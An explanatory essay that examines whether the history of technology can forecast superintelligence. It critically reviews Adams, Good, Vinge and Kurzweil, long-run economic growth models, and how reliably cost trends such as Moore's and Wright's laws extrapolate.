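# Can the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Its Ethics Be Forecast from the History of Technology?

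## How does the argument from past progress to superintelligence run?

Supporters of the argument from accelerating progress use the history of technology to forecast artificial intelligence (AI). They hold that inventions have come faster and faster, will continue to do so, and will lead within decades to machines more intelligent than people. Many of them call the break that would follow "the singularity". The American historian Henry Adams worked out a version of the argument in the 1900s, before electronic computers existed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote the best-known version, and in July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived.

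Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people in virtually all domains, and under stricter definitions it must also outperform large groups of experts. An intelligence explosion is one proposed route from AGI to superintelligence, in which AI improves AI, each improved system makes the next round of improvements, and progress keeps getting faster.

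### Three shapes of growth

"Acceleration" can refer to quite different curves, and they support different forecasts.

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. A quantity that doubles every ten years is 1,024 times larger after a century. Its growth rate is proportional to its size (dx/dt = rx), so it becomes enormous but never infinite, and no date on the curve is special.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings take only twenty years in total. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is dx/dt = kx². Its solution, x = 1/(k(T − t)), goes to infinity at the date T, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real technology reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic curve that fits the past well is mostly evidence that the pattern has to break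 before T.

An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its standard equation, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), is the exponential equation with an extra factor, (1 − x/K), that slows growth as x approaches the ceiling K. While x is far below K, this factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. With only early data, it is very hard to tell where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

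### Adams's coal and von Neumann's remark

In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) measured progress by coal, estimating that the power the world drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this roughly against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought close enough. He had no statistics for the years before about 1820, so he assumed a doubling period and remarked that other formulas would do as well. If progress continued at the current rate, he wrote, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and one more generation of acceleration would require "a new social mind".

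Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) proposed a much steeper curve. He divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would therefore last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, human thought would reach that limit in about 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the debate by two political scientists at Georgetown University, mentions only the later date, which makes Adams look more prescient than he was.

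A worse problem with the calculation is that its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years gives an electric phase of about 17 years. But 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. Counted in centuries, the phase would last 173 years. A law of history cannot give a different answer when the units change, so Adams's dates carry no information, whatever one thinks of his evidence from coal. The earlier doubling rule does not have this defect.

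The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memorial essay *John von Neumann*, his friend and colleague Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, which contains no data, no date and no mention of intelligent machines.

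### Good's mechanism and Vinge's deadline

The idea that machines could outdo their makers entered the argument separately. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British statistician I. J. Good explained how that might happen.

Good (1962) argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. For a small percentage more, they could build one with that of the baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster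 than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

A shorter and more famous version comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided that it stayed docile. Good also expected the step from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence to be cheap, perhaps doubling the cost.

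This reasoning doesn't rely on any historical curve, and it would work equally well if technology had advanced at a slow, constant pace since the Stone Age. But the word "unquestionably" is unjustified, because a machine that can design a better machine need not set off an explosion. If the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, the improvements never stop, but the machine never gets more than about a fifth better than it was at the start. An explosion requires each gain to make the next one at least about as large, or as quick, as the last. Whether that happens is an empirical question that the definition of ultraintelligence cannot settle. Good considered in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but guessed that it did not. The volume's editor added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very capable machine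 for a long time.

Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 1978, but by 1965 he said only that one was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his timing but does not test the mechanism he proposed.

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined the trend in computer hardware with Good's idea of feedback. Hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and from that trend he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has four years left. He used Good's feedback to explain why progress would then break from its past trend, since minds better than ours would drive it and also create still better minds, on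 a shorter time scale. He thought that von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would merely get "a glut of technical riches".

### Kurzweil's law and Urban's time traveller

Kurzweil relied more on the trend itself. In his law of accelerating returns, he claimed that technology as a whole advances exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. Kurzweil (2004) applied this to every kind of evolution in a short statement of the law in *What's Your Law?*. Evolution, he wrote, created humans, who created technology and now use advanced technology to create the next generation of it.

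Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reported that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of that record. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to continue the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, and expected three-dimensional computing to be the sixth.

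This is also his answer to the S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over. The result, in the phrase that Fisher and Severini quote, is "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last. The record so far supports this answer, since engineers found a successor four times in a row. But the law does not explain why a sixth technology must be ready when the fifth reaches its limit. Kurzweil also extends the law back to the Big Bang, where the evidence is very different in quality from data on computer prices and speeds. To explain why our ancestors noticed no acceleration, Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, pointed out that an exponential is so flat in its early stage that it looks like no trend at all. A flat early record therefore cannot count as evidence for the law.

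Exponential growth has no date at which its pattern changes, so even if the law is right, it does not by itself imply a singularity. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. They also depend on a comparison between computing power and human brains.

Many people met this argument through a blog post, *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015). Urban imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015 and showing him cars, recorded music, sport watched from 1,000 miles away, and a face-to-face chat with someone on the other side of the country. He supposes that the shock might kill the man. If the man from 1750 did the same to someone from 1500, that person would be impressed but survive. To cause a fatal shock, he would have to fetch someone from about 12,000 BC, before farming and cities. A hunter-gatherer from that time would have to go back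 more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language, because someone from 24,000 BC would be unimpressed. The interval needed for a fatal shock thus falls from over 100,000 years to what Urban calls about 12,000 (nearly 14,000 on his own dates), and then to about 250. Urban attributes the pattern to Kurzweil's law.

Urban's story is hard to beat as a vivid illustration of acceleration, but it is thin evidence, since nobody has measured the shock and Urban picks the stopping points. It also fits two different growth curves, which lead to very different forecasts. If a fatal shock takes a fixed amount of new technology, exponential growth will produce one at ever shorter intervals. If it takes a fixed multiple of what the traveller already knew, exponential growth would keep the intervals equal, and Urban's shrinking ones would imply something closer to hyperbolic growth.

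The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a weaker conclusion from history. According to the notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, he opens his 2014 book by pointing to earlier jumps in economic growth, perhaps at the farming and industrial revolutions, and concludes that another large jump is plausible. Fisher and Severini call this kind of position "weak transformationalism", as opposed to the strong kind, which holds that the outcome is inevitable.

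### The argument as five premises

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Technological progress has accelerated over the course of history.
2. The acceleration will continue.
3. Computing will, as a result, match the power of the human brain.
4. Machines will then pass human ability and become superintelligent.
5. The ethical consequences that people now expect will follow.

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true, at least if we read the second as a claim about computing. Premise 1 could be false because Adams, Kurzweil and Urban all chose measures that favored it. Computers would still keep improving, and the rest of the argument depends only on computers.

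Premise 2 could fail because a real acceleration has ended. Vinge himself described a future in which hardware performance begins to level off because engineers cannot automate the design work needed for further progress. But if this happened late enough, the machines in premises 3 and 4 could already exist.

Premise 3 depends on how much computing a brain does, and some participants at a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes thought computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of that. Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings, or 33 years at one doubling a year, so an error of this kind would mostly change the predicted date, unless the trend ends first. Premise 4 could hold even if premise 3 is false because, as Good noted, the brain may perform far more operations than a computer made of reliable parts would need.

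Premise 4 could fail because we might have enough hardware without knowing what to run on it. Some philosophers deny that a machine could be intelligent at all. Fisher and Severini treat whether it could as one of three disagreements that technical knowledge cannot resolve, along with how far ahead one may forecast and what shape progress takes. The philosophical objection weakens the forecast less than it may seem to, since a device that designs better devices would transform industry whether or not it counted as intelligent.

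Premise 5 could be false even if ultraintelligent machines are built. Good wondered whether it would be right to dismantle such a machine once it became obsolete. If these machines feel nothing, however intelligent they are, much of that problem disappears.

An argument with this many premises is weaker than it seems. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all of them together only about a 33% chance. But the conclusion could still be true if a premise is false. Good's reasoning, for example, starts at premise 4 and does not depend on evidence about coal or transistor counts.

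The premises also mix three kinds of forecast: what machines will be able to do, what societies will do with them, and which moral problems will arise. Trends in computing power bear directly only on the first. Vinge's claim that nobody will stop the singularity, even if every government fears it, is a forecast about governments and firms. He bases it on the economic and military advantage of each advance in automation, and no hardware trend could confirm it. People can raise moral questions well before the machines exist. Good's 1962 forecast for 1978 was wrong, but in the same few pages he raised unemployment caused by robots and the possibility that machines feel pain.

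Skill at one kind of forecast also does not guarantee skill at another, or continued success at the same kind. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War and about the fighting itself were "amazingly correct". After 1945, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to happen almost immediately, but it did not. Ulam suspected that von Neumann's view of history was too purely rational, possibly because game theory had influenced him too much.

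## Has technology really accelerated throughout history?

Nobody can measure technology as a whole directly, so testing the first premise over thousands of years requires a proxy. Kurzweil used a list of milestones. Economists have used population and economic output, which have the advantage of being numerical, although the figures for most of history are reconstructed from very little evidence.

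### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's chart of milestones, best known from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. As Fisher and Severini summarize it, the milestones run from the first life through brains capable of abstract thought to human technology. They fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between them shrinking from a billion years or more to decades.

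An obvious worry is that Kurzweil picked events that fit his conclusion. He tried to address this by combining fifteen lists of key events. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, supplied much of the data but did not share Kurzweil's conclusion. He argued that innovation would already be slowing by the late 2010s.

People also remember recent events better and list them more densely, and combining fifteen lists does not correct for this if all the compilers share the habit. Suppose someone names ten events from between 10 and 100 years ago, ten from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, ten from the 9,000 years before that, and so on, spread evenly along the logarithmic scale. The next event on the list will then come about 200 years after one that is 1,000 years old, but about 20 years after one that is 100 years old. This gives a straight line like Kurzweil's even if invention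 never sped up. A Roman with the same habit would have drawn the same line and concluded that history was accelerating towards his own time.

Recent centuries may really contain more great events, since far more people were alive who could invent things. But we can't separate that effect from selective memory using the chart. The chart is also an odd illustration of Kurzweil's law, which is about exponential growth. If the wait after each event is always the same fraction of the time from that event to the chart's "present", the pattern is hyperbolic, and the waits shrink to nothing at that present rather than in 2045.

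This method can produce a singularity from very few dates. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the economist David Roodman (2020) describes how François Meyer announced a law of evolutionary acceleration in 1947. Meyer's data from human history were four upswings, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The intervals between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each around 40% of the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many upswings would occur before about 2180, but four dates are weak evidence for that conclusion.

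### Hanson's growth modes

Analysts who measure acceleration by world output, the value of everything people produce in a year, don't have to choose which events to count. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of output as three periods of exponential growth, each with its own fixed doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it became dominant | Doublings of output it brought |
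|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The last row looks strange because Hanson's model treats the industrial revolution as a very slow transition, only half complete in 2020. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. He thought fast-growing activities are common and almost always slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them, but that very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match.

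Each mode in the table grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson reasoned that another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between one and three weeks, and that such a jump might well come within a century. He based this on only two jumps, plus a third taken from the growth of animal brains over 550 million years.

The model also makes the more modest prediction that growth halfway through a transition should be the average of the old and new rates. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11% a year, so the world economy should have been growing 5% to 6% a year around 2020. NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* estimates growth of 2.7% for 2025 and forecasts about the same through 2027. At that rate, output takes 26 years to double.

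The foraging row deserves very little weight. Hanson took his estimate of half a million people in about 750,000 BC from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's inhabited area by its population density again and got 9.65 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC. Hanson's starting figure of 10,000 people comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern humans descend, and many more people may have been alive at the time. Even if the prehistoric population estimates were correct, the growth could simply reflect people spreading into empty continents.

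### Kremer's feedback from people to ideas

Hanson's modes describe an acceleration but do little to explain it. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed that a larger population produces more ideas, and that for most of history those ideas made it possible to feed more people.

Inventing something takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population: (dA/dt)/A = gp, where A is the level of technology, p is population and g is inventiveness per person. Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population grows until income falls back to a fixed level. Better technology then produces more people instead of richer people. The growth rate of population follows that of technology, so it is also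 proportional to p. This gives dp/dt = kp², the simplest hyperbolic equation.

The Malthusian half of the model has decent support. The economists Ashraf and Galor compared countries between AD 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land raised population density but had no significant effect on living standards.

The other half fits well over the long run for such a crude model. In Kremer's table, world population rises about 750-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960, and its growth rate rises about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2% a year. Over shorter periods the fit can be poor. Between 1000 BC and AD 600, population rose from 50 million to 200 million while its growth rate fell from 0.14% to 0.05% a year. The model predicts that the growth rate should have risen, and it does not explain the fall.

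Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those that started with larger populations had faster growth in both technology and population. I think this is the kind of evidence the theory most needs, because it does not depend on a single curve for the whole world. But there are only a few such societies, and Roodman considered the figures for the Americas before European contact too sparse and uncertain to model formally.

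### The mathematics of a blow-up

Growth can be hyperbolic without being exactly proportional to size. Let Y be output, and suppose that

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The growth rate, (dY/dt)/Y, is then aY^b. If b is 0, growth is exponential, and if b is 1, this is Kremer's equation. Dividing both sides by Y^(1+b) and integrating from a starting level Y0 at time 0 gives

Y^(−b) = Y0^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(abY0^b), when Y becomes infinite. This happens for any b above zero, and a smaller b changes only the date.

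Going from Y to 2Y takes (1 − 2^(−b))/(abY^b) years. The next doubling starts from 2Y instead of Y, so it takes 2^(−b) times as long. With b = 0.5, this factor is about 0.71. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next four take about 14, 10, 7 and 5 years, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes about 68 years.

The same equation provides a quick check on any forecast of this kind. The growth rate at any moment must equal 1 divided by the product of b and the number of years left. With b = 0.5 and 50 years to go, the economy should be growing at 4% a year.

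### Roodman's projection

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. But Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman applied the idea to output, where the slowdown has been milder. He illustrates the feedback with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles the first three, output doubles. If it doubles technology as well, output doubles again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation every input triples and output grows ninefold. Better technology makes all the other inputs more productive, so growth speeds up.

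His data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects all later ones, and estimated b at 0.55. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses a different model and gets almost the same exponent. In that model, population and surplus per person both grow in proportion to 1/(T − t), so total surplus grows in proportion to 1/(T − t)², which is the case b = 0.5. The model covers the years up to 1973.

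Starting from 2019 output, Roodman's preferred model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the model is right, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but Roodman does not believe in infinite output. He mentions that inventions take time to spread and that energy is finite, and in one of his simulations the boom uses up natural resources and output collapses. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, projected a singularity for 2052, give or take ten years, and likewise interpreted it as a change to some new kind of behavior.

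The 2047 date has problems even as a rough guide to timing. A smooth curve with b = 0.55 that goes to infinity in 2047 should have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 and about 8% in 2025, but actual growth was less than half of that. When Roodman stopped the same data series in 2000, the median predicted date was 2031, so adding nineteen years of data moved the predicted date back by sixteen years.

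### One curve or a few jumps?

Most of Roodman's ancient output figures are essentially population figures. The one for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. He had income estimates for only a few dates, and between them he assumed that income rose with population. He used error ranges of plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. Moving the figures up or down by about these amounts shifts the median date only to 2043 or 2050. But this test moves all the old figures in the same direction. Errors that differ from one date to the next would affect the result more, because they change the shape of the curve.

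In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel looked for the source of Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC. As far as he could tell, they go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined archaeological data and found very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. If anything, the best-grounded datasets counted slightly against one. He concluded that a one-off transition to faster growth fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbolic trend.

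Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who disagreed with much of this, accepted that the population estimate for AD 1 may be too uncertain to use. Kremer's table puts it at 170 million. With that estimate, population doubles about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth appears to accelerate. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed down. An error of that size is well within the 75% range.

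Christiano defended the smooth curve mainly by arguing that a series of separate exponentials has more adjustable parameters, and a model with more parameters should fit better whether or not it is true. This weakens one of Hanson's results, an average error of 1.8% for a sum of four exponentials compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, because four exponentials have eight parameters and a hyperbola has two or three. Christiano also argued that three exponentials fit very badly after 1500, when the data are best.

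Roodman's own tests give some support to the other side. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the earlier surprises to the data. In reply to Garfinkel, Roodman granted that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and that all of them may be behind us. But he objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, although any b above 0 produces a singularity. He added that jumps like Hanson's would also converge on a date if each came sooner than the last.

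The evidence from before 1500 is too poor to settle whether technology has accelerated throughout history. Both sides agree that growth was far faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, but that fits either a smooth curve or a few jumps.

### The slowdown since about 1970

The recent record is much better, and it counts against the claim that acceleration is continuous. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting in the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the one that followed was taking even longer. Slate Star Codex's *1960* makes the same point with a graph of doubling times. They fell in a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century, but then they stopped falling.

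World totals make recent technological progress look faster than it was, because poor countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that already exists. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, according to a report on explosive growth by the research funder Open Philanthropy. Roodman gives an average of 1.7% a year for the United States since 1820. On this measure, growth had stopped accelerating before Adams published his law in 1904.

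Official statistics miss some improvements in the quality and variety of goods. The economic historian Brad De Long once allowed for this by adding an extra fourfold gain between 1800 and 2000. Spread evenly over the two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year, which raises the growth rate but doesn't make it accelerate. For the missing improvements to produce an acceleration, statisticians would have to miss more of them each decade.

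A better reply is that the slowdown has a known cause. In Kremer's feedback loop, more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began to have fewer children, and the Open Philanthropy report argues that this broke the link from output to labor. Capital and technology could still grow with output, but they did not produce increasing returns on their own. Each advance now also takes more research effort, so the lack of additional people matters more.

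AI could restore the link. If machines can do the work that people do, including research, an economy can turn its output directly into more workers by building more computers, without being limited by birth rates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that such biological limits might change once machine intelligence can substitute for human labor. Roodman, too, considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

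This is a good argument about what sufficiently capable AI would do, but past acceleration is no longer evidence that such AI will arrive, as it was in the original argument. Here, acceleration resumes only if powerful AI arrives, so the evidence for its arrival has to come from elsewhere. Roodman's date of 2047 is also weakened, because it comes from a curve on which the feedback never stopped. On this account, the feedback stopped decades ago and will restart whenever machines can replace enough labor. The growth figures for 2025 show no sign that it has restarted yet.

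The long record therefore supports the first premise only in a weak form. Growth has changed speed enormously at least once, and probably twice, so the steady rates of the past 150 years may not continue for the next 50. The estimated chance of another jump depends on whether one counts years or doublings in output. Two jumps in 12,000 years suggest a chance of less than 2% per century. If jumps instead come after a certain number of doublings, the next one is overdue, since in Hanson's model output has already doubled more times under industry than it did under foraging or farming. Projecting from those two modes gave him dates of 1976 and 1996 for the next jump.

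## How far ahead can a technology trend be extended?

The second premise, that the acceleration will continue, is easier to test than the first. It has to hold only for computing, and individual technologies are much better documented than the world economy. Many have yearly price records, so researchers can extend a trend as it stood at an earlier date and see how far off the forecast would have been.

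### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, described the number of transistors on a chip as doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, as Modis (2012) recalls in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. The difference between the two rates grows large over long periods. If the count doubled yearly until 1975 and every two years after that, it rose about 33,000-fold between 1965 and 1985. A forecast that extended the first rate over the same twenty years would have predicted a rise of about a millionfold, 32 times too high.

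Researchers now apply the name "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. The cost after t years is p = p0·e^(μt), where p0 is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper.

Wright's law is older. In a 1936 paper on the cost of airplanes, Theodore Wright related cost to experience instead of time. On this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

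c = c1·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, c1 is the cost of the first unit and w measures how fast the makers learn. With w = 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the unit cost by 20%, whether from 100 airplanes to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

If production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecast. Substituting x = e^(gt) into Wright's formula gives a cost of c1·e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −wg. If production slows, Moore's law still predicts that cost will fall at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that it will fall more slowly. If Wright was right, nobody can forecast the price of computing from the date alone, because the trend lasts only while chip purchases keep growing rapidly.

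### Testing the laws on old data

Béla Nagy and three colleagues (2013) compared these two laws and four others on price records for 62 technologies, forecasting from past dates and checking the results. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law not far behind, according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Forecasts further ahead had steadily larger errors. The team's measure, the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost, grew by about 2.5% for each year ahead.

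The two laws' close results do not show which one describes the real cause. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that their forecasts nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect if production had mostly grown exponentially.

One of Nagy's colleagues, J. Doyne Farmer, then worked with François Lafond on how large the errors ought to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

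y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk, the log cost y changes each year by the usual amount μ plus a random shock n, whose standard deviation is K. The effect of a bad year is permanent, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended. With an ordinary trend line, the cost soon returns to the line after a bad year.

Suppose a forecaster has m years of data, averages the past changes to estimate μ, and extends the trend T years ahead. The shocks still to come add K²T to the variance of the error. The forecaster has also estimated the drift imperfectly, with a variance of K²/m, and this mistake repeats in every future year, which adds K²T²/m. Altogether:

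error variance ≈ K²(T + T²/m)

With little data, the variance is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) because the forecaster must also estimate K.

If K = 0.15, cost typically strays about 15% from its trend in a year. For a forecast 20 years ahead from 20 years of data, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 20) = 0.9. Its square root is 0.95, and e^0.95 is about 2.6, so the typical error is a factor of 2.6 in either direction. The factor is 1.8 at 10 years ahead and 5.2 at 40 years.

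How much that error matters depends on how fast the technology improves. If log cost falls by 0.10 a year, cost falls about sevenfold in 20 years. A typical error in either direction would make the fall as small as threefold or as large as nineteenfold. A forecaster could be confident that the technology will get cheaper, but not about how much. A forecast of when it would reach a given price would typically be wrong by nine or ten years.

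Transistors have larger shocks (K = 0.24), but their log price fell by 0.50 a year. The same calculation gives a typical error of a factor of 4.6, which equals only three years of price decline at that rate. This supports forecasters like Kurzweil, because when a trend is that steep, a large mistake about the level needed changes the predicted date only slightly.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies. For every possible past year, they estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes up to that point and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicts, provided that it allows for good and bad years coming in runs. Based on these results, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

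A weakness of the test is that it excluded 13 of the original 66 technologies because they showed no significant improvement. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to exclude. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use two years later. By 2013 solar modules were about 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity cost two or three times as much as at the start. So the formula is for technologies already known to be improving, such as computing.

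The sample is also narrower than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals. Many of the chemical price records stop in the early 1970s, before the first oil shock. The tests cover forecasts up to 20 years ahead, whereas Kurzweil's forecasts in his 2005 book extend 40 years, to 2045.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

A random walk with constant drift has no ceiling, so the formula does not allow for a trend that levels off. An S-curve does level off, but early data give little information about the height of its ceiling, as a short calculation shows.

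An S-curve with ceiling M can be written as x = E/(1 + E/M), where E is the exponential it first follows. Two S-curves can have the same early growth but different ceilings, say 100 and 1,000. When the exponential reaches 11.1, the lower curve is at 10.0 and the higher one at 11.0, a gap of about 9%. One ordinary year's shock in the example above would be enough to hide that gap, yet the lower curve has just over three doublings left and the higher one has between six and seven. The difference is obvious by the time the curves reach 50 and 91, but half of the lower curve's growth is already over.

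Modis's own fits to world population show how much a forecast can depend on the starting date of the data. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis fitted an S-curve to twentieth-century data and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In 2012 he fitted another to data since the time of Christ and got 1,750 billion, to be reached around the year 2700. The second ceiling is almost 200 times the first, and the uncertainty he gave for it, up to 75% either way, is far too small to account for the difference.

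### Kurzweil against Modis

In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis objected that "nothing in nature follows a pure exponential" and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for the whole. He also disputed Kurzweil's claim that computing was approaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth begins to look explosive. An exponential has no such point, and the apparent bend on a chart moves when the vertical scale changes.

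Modis then used the knee anyway, to estimate how much growth was left. For US oil production, world population and Moore's law, he compared the level at which growth had started to look explosive with the ceiling. In 2006 he concluded that the ceiling is always less than 100 times the level at the knee. Even if the trend lasted until 2045, computers would stay below 10^25 FLOP per second, whereas Kurzweil forecast 10^50 and beyond. By 2012 Modis had lowered that limit to 14 times.

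This argument is weak because, as Modis had just explained, the position of the knee is a matter of taste. The knee was at 28% of his ceiling if the population explosion began around 1950, but at 8% if it began in the seventeenth century. He also didn't know the ceiling for Moore's law, so he took it from the industry's guesses about how many more generations of chips were possible.

In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil said he had made the same point about S-curves himself. In 2001 he had predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he saw no slowdown in his own measure, calculations per second per dollar. He estimated that it had already improved by a factor of trillions and that the laws of physics allowed another improvement by a factor of trillions.

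Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but he argues that these small curves add up to a large S-curve with its own ceiling. Slow periods separate the small curves, each about as long as the fast period before it. In his scheme, the small curves take longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards its end, so if new products replace old ones three times as often as they used to, the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil, who wrote in 2001 that the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade, sees such shortening as proof of acceleration.

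So they agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. They mainly disagree about how far away the large ceiling is, and neither has a good way of finding it. Physics sets an upper limit on what anyone could build, but engineers may not reach that limit and customers may not pay for them to do so. Modis's method depends on the large curve being symmetrical, which nobody can check until the curve is complete.

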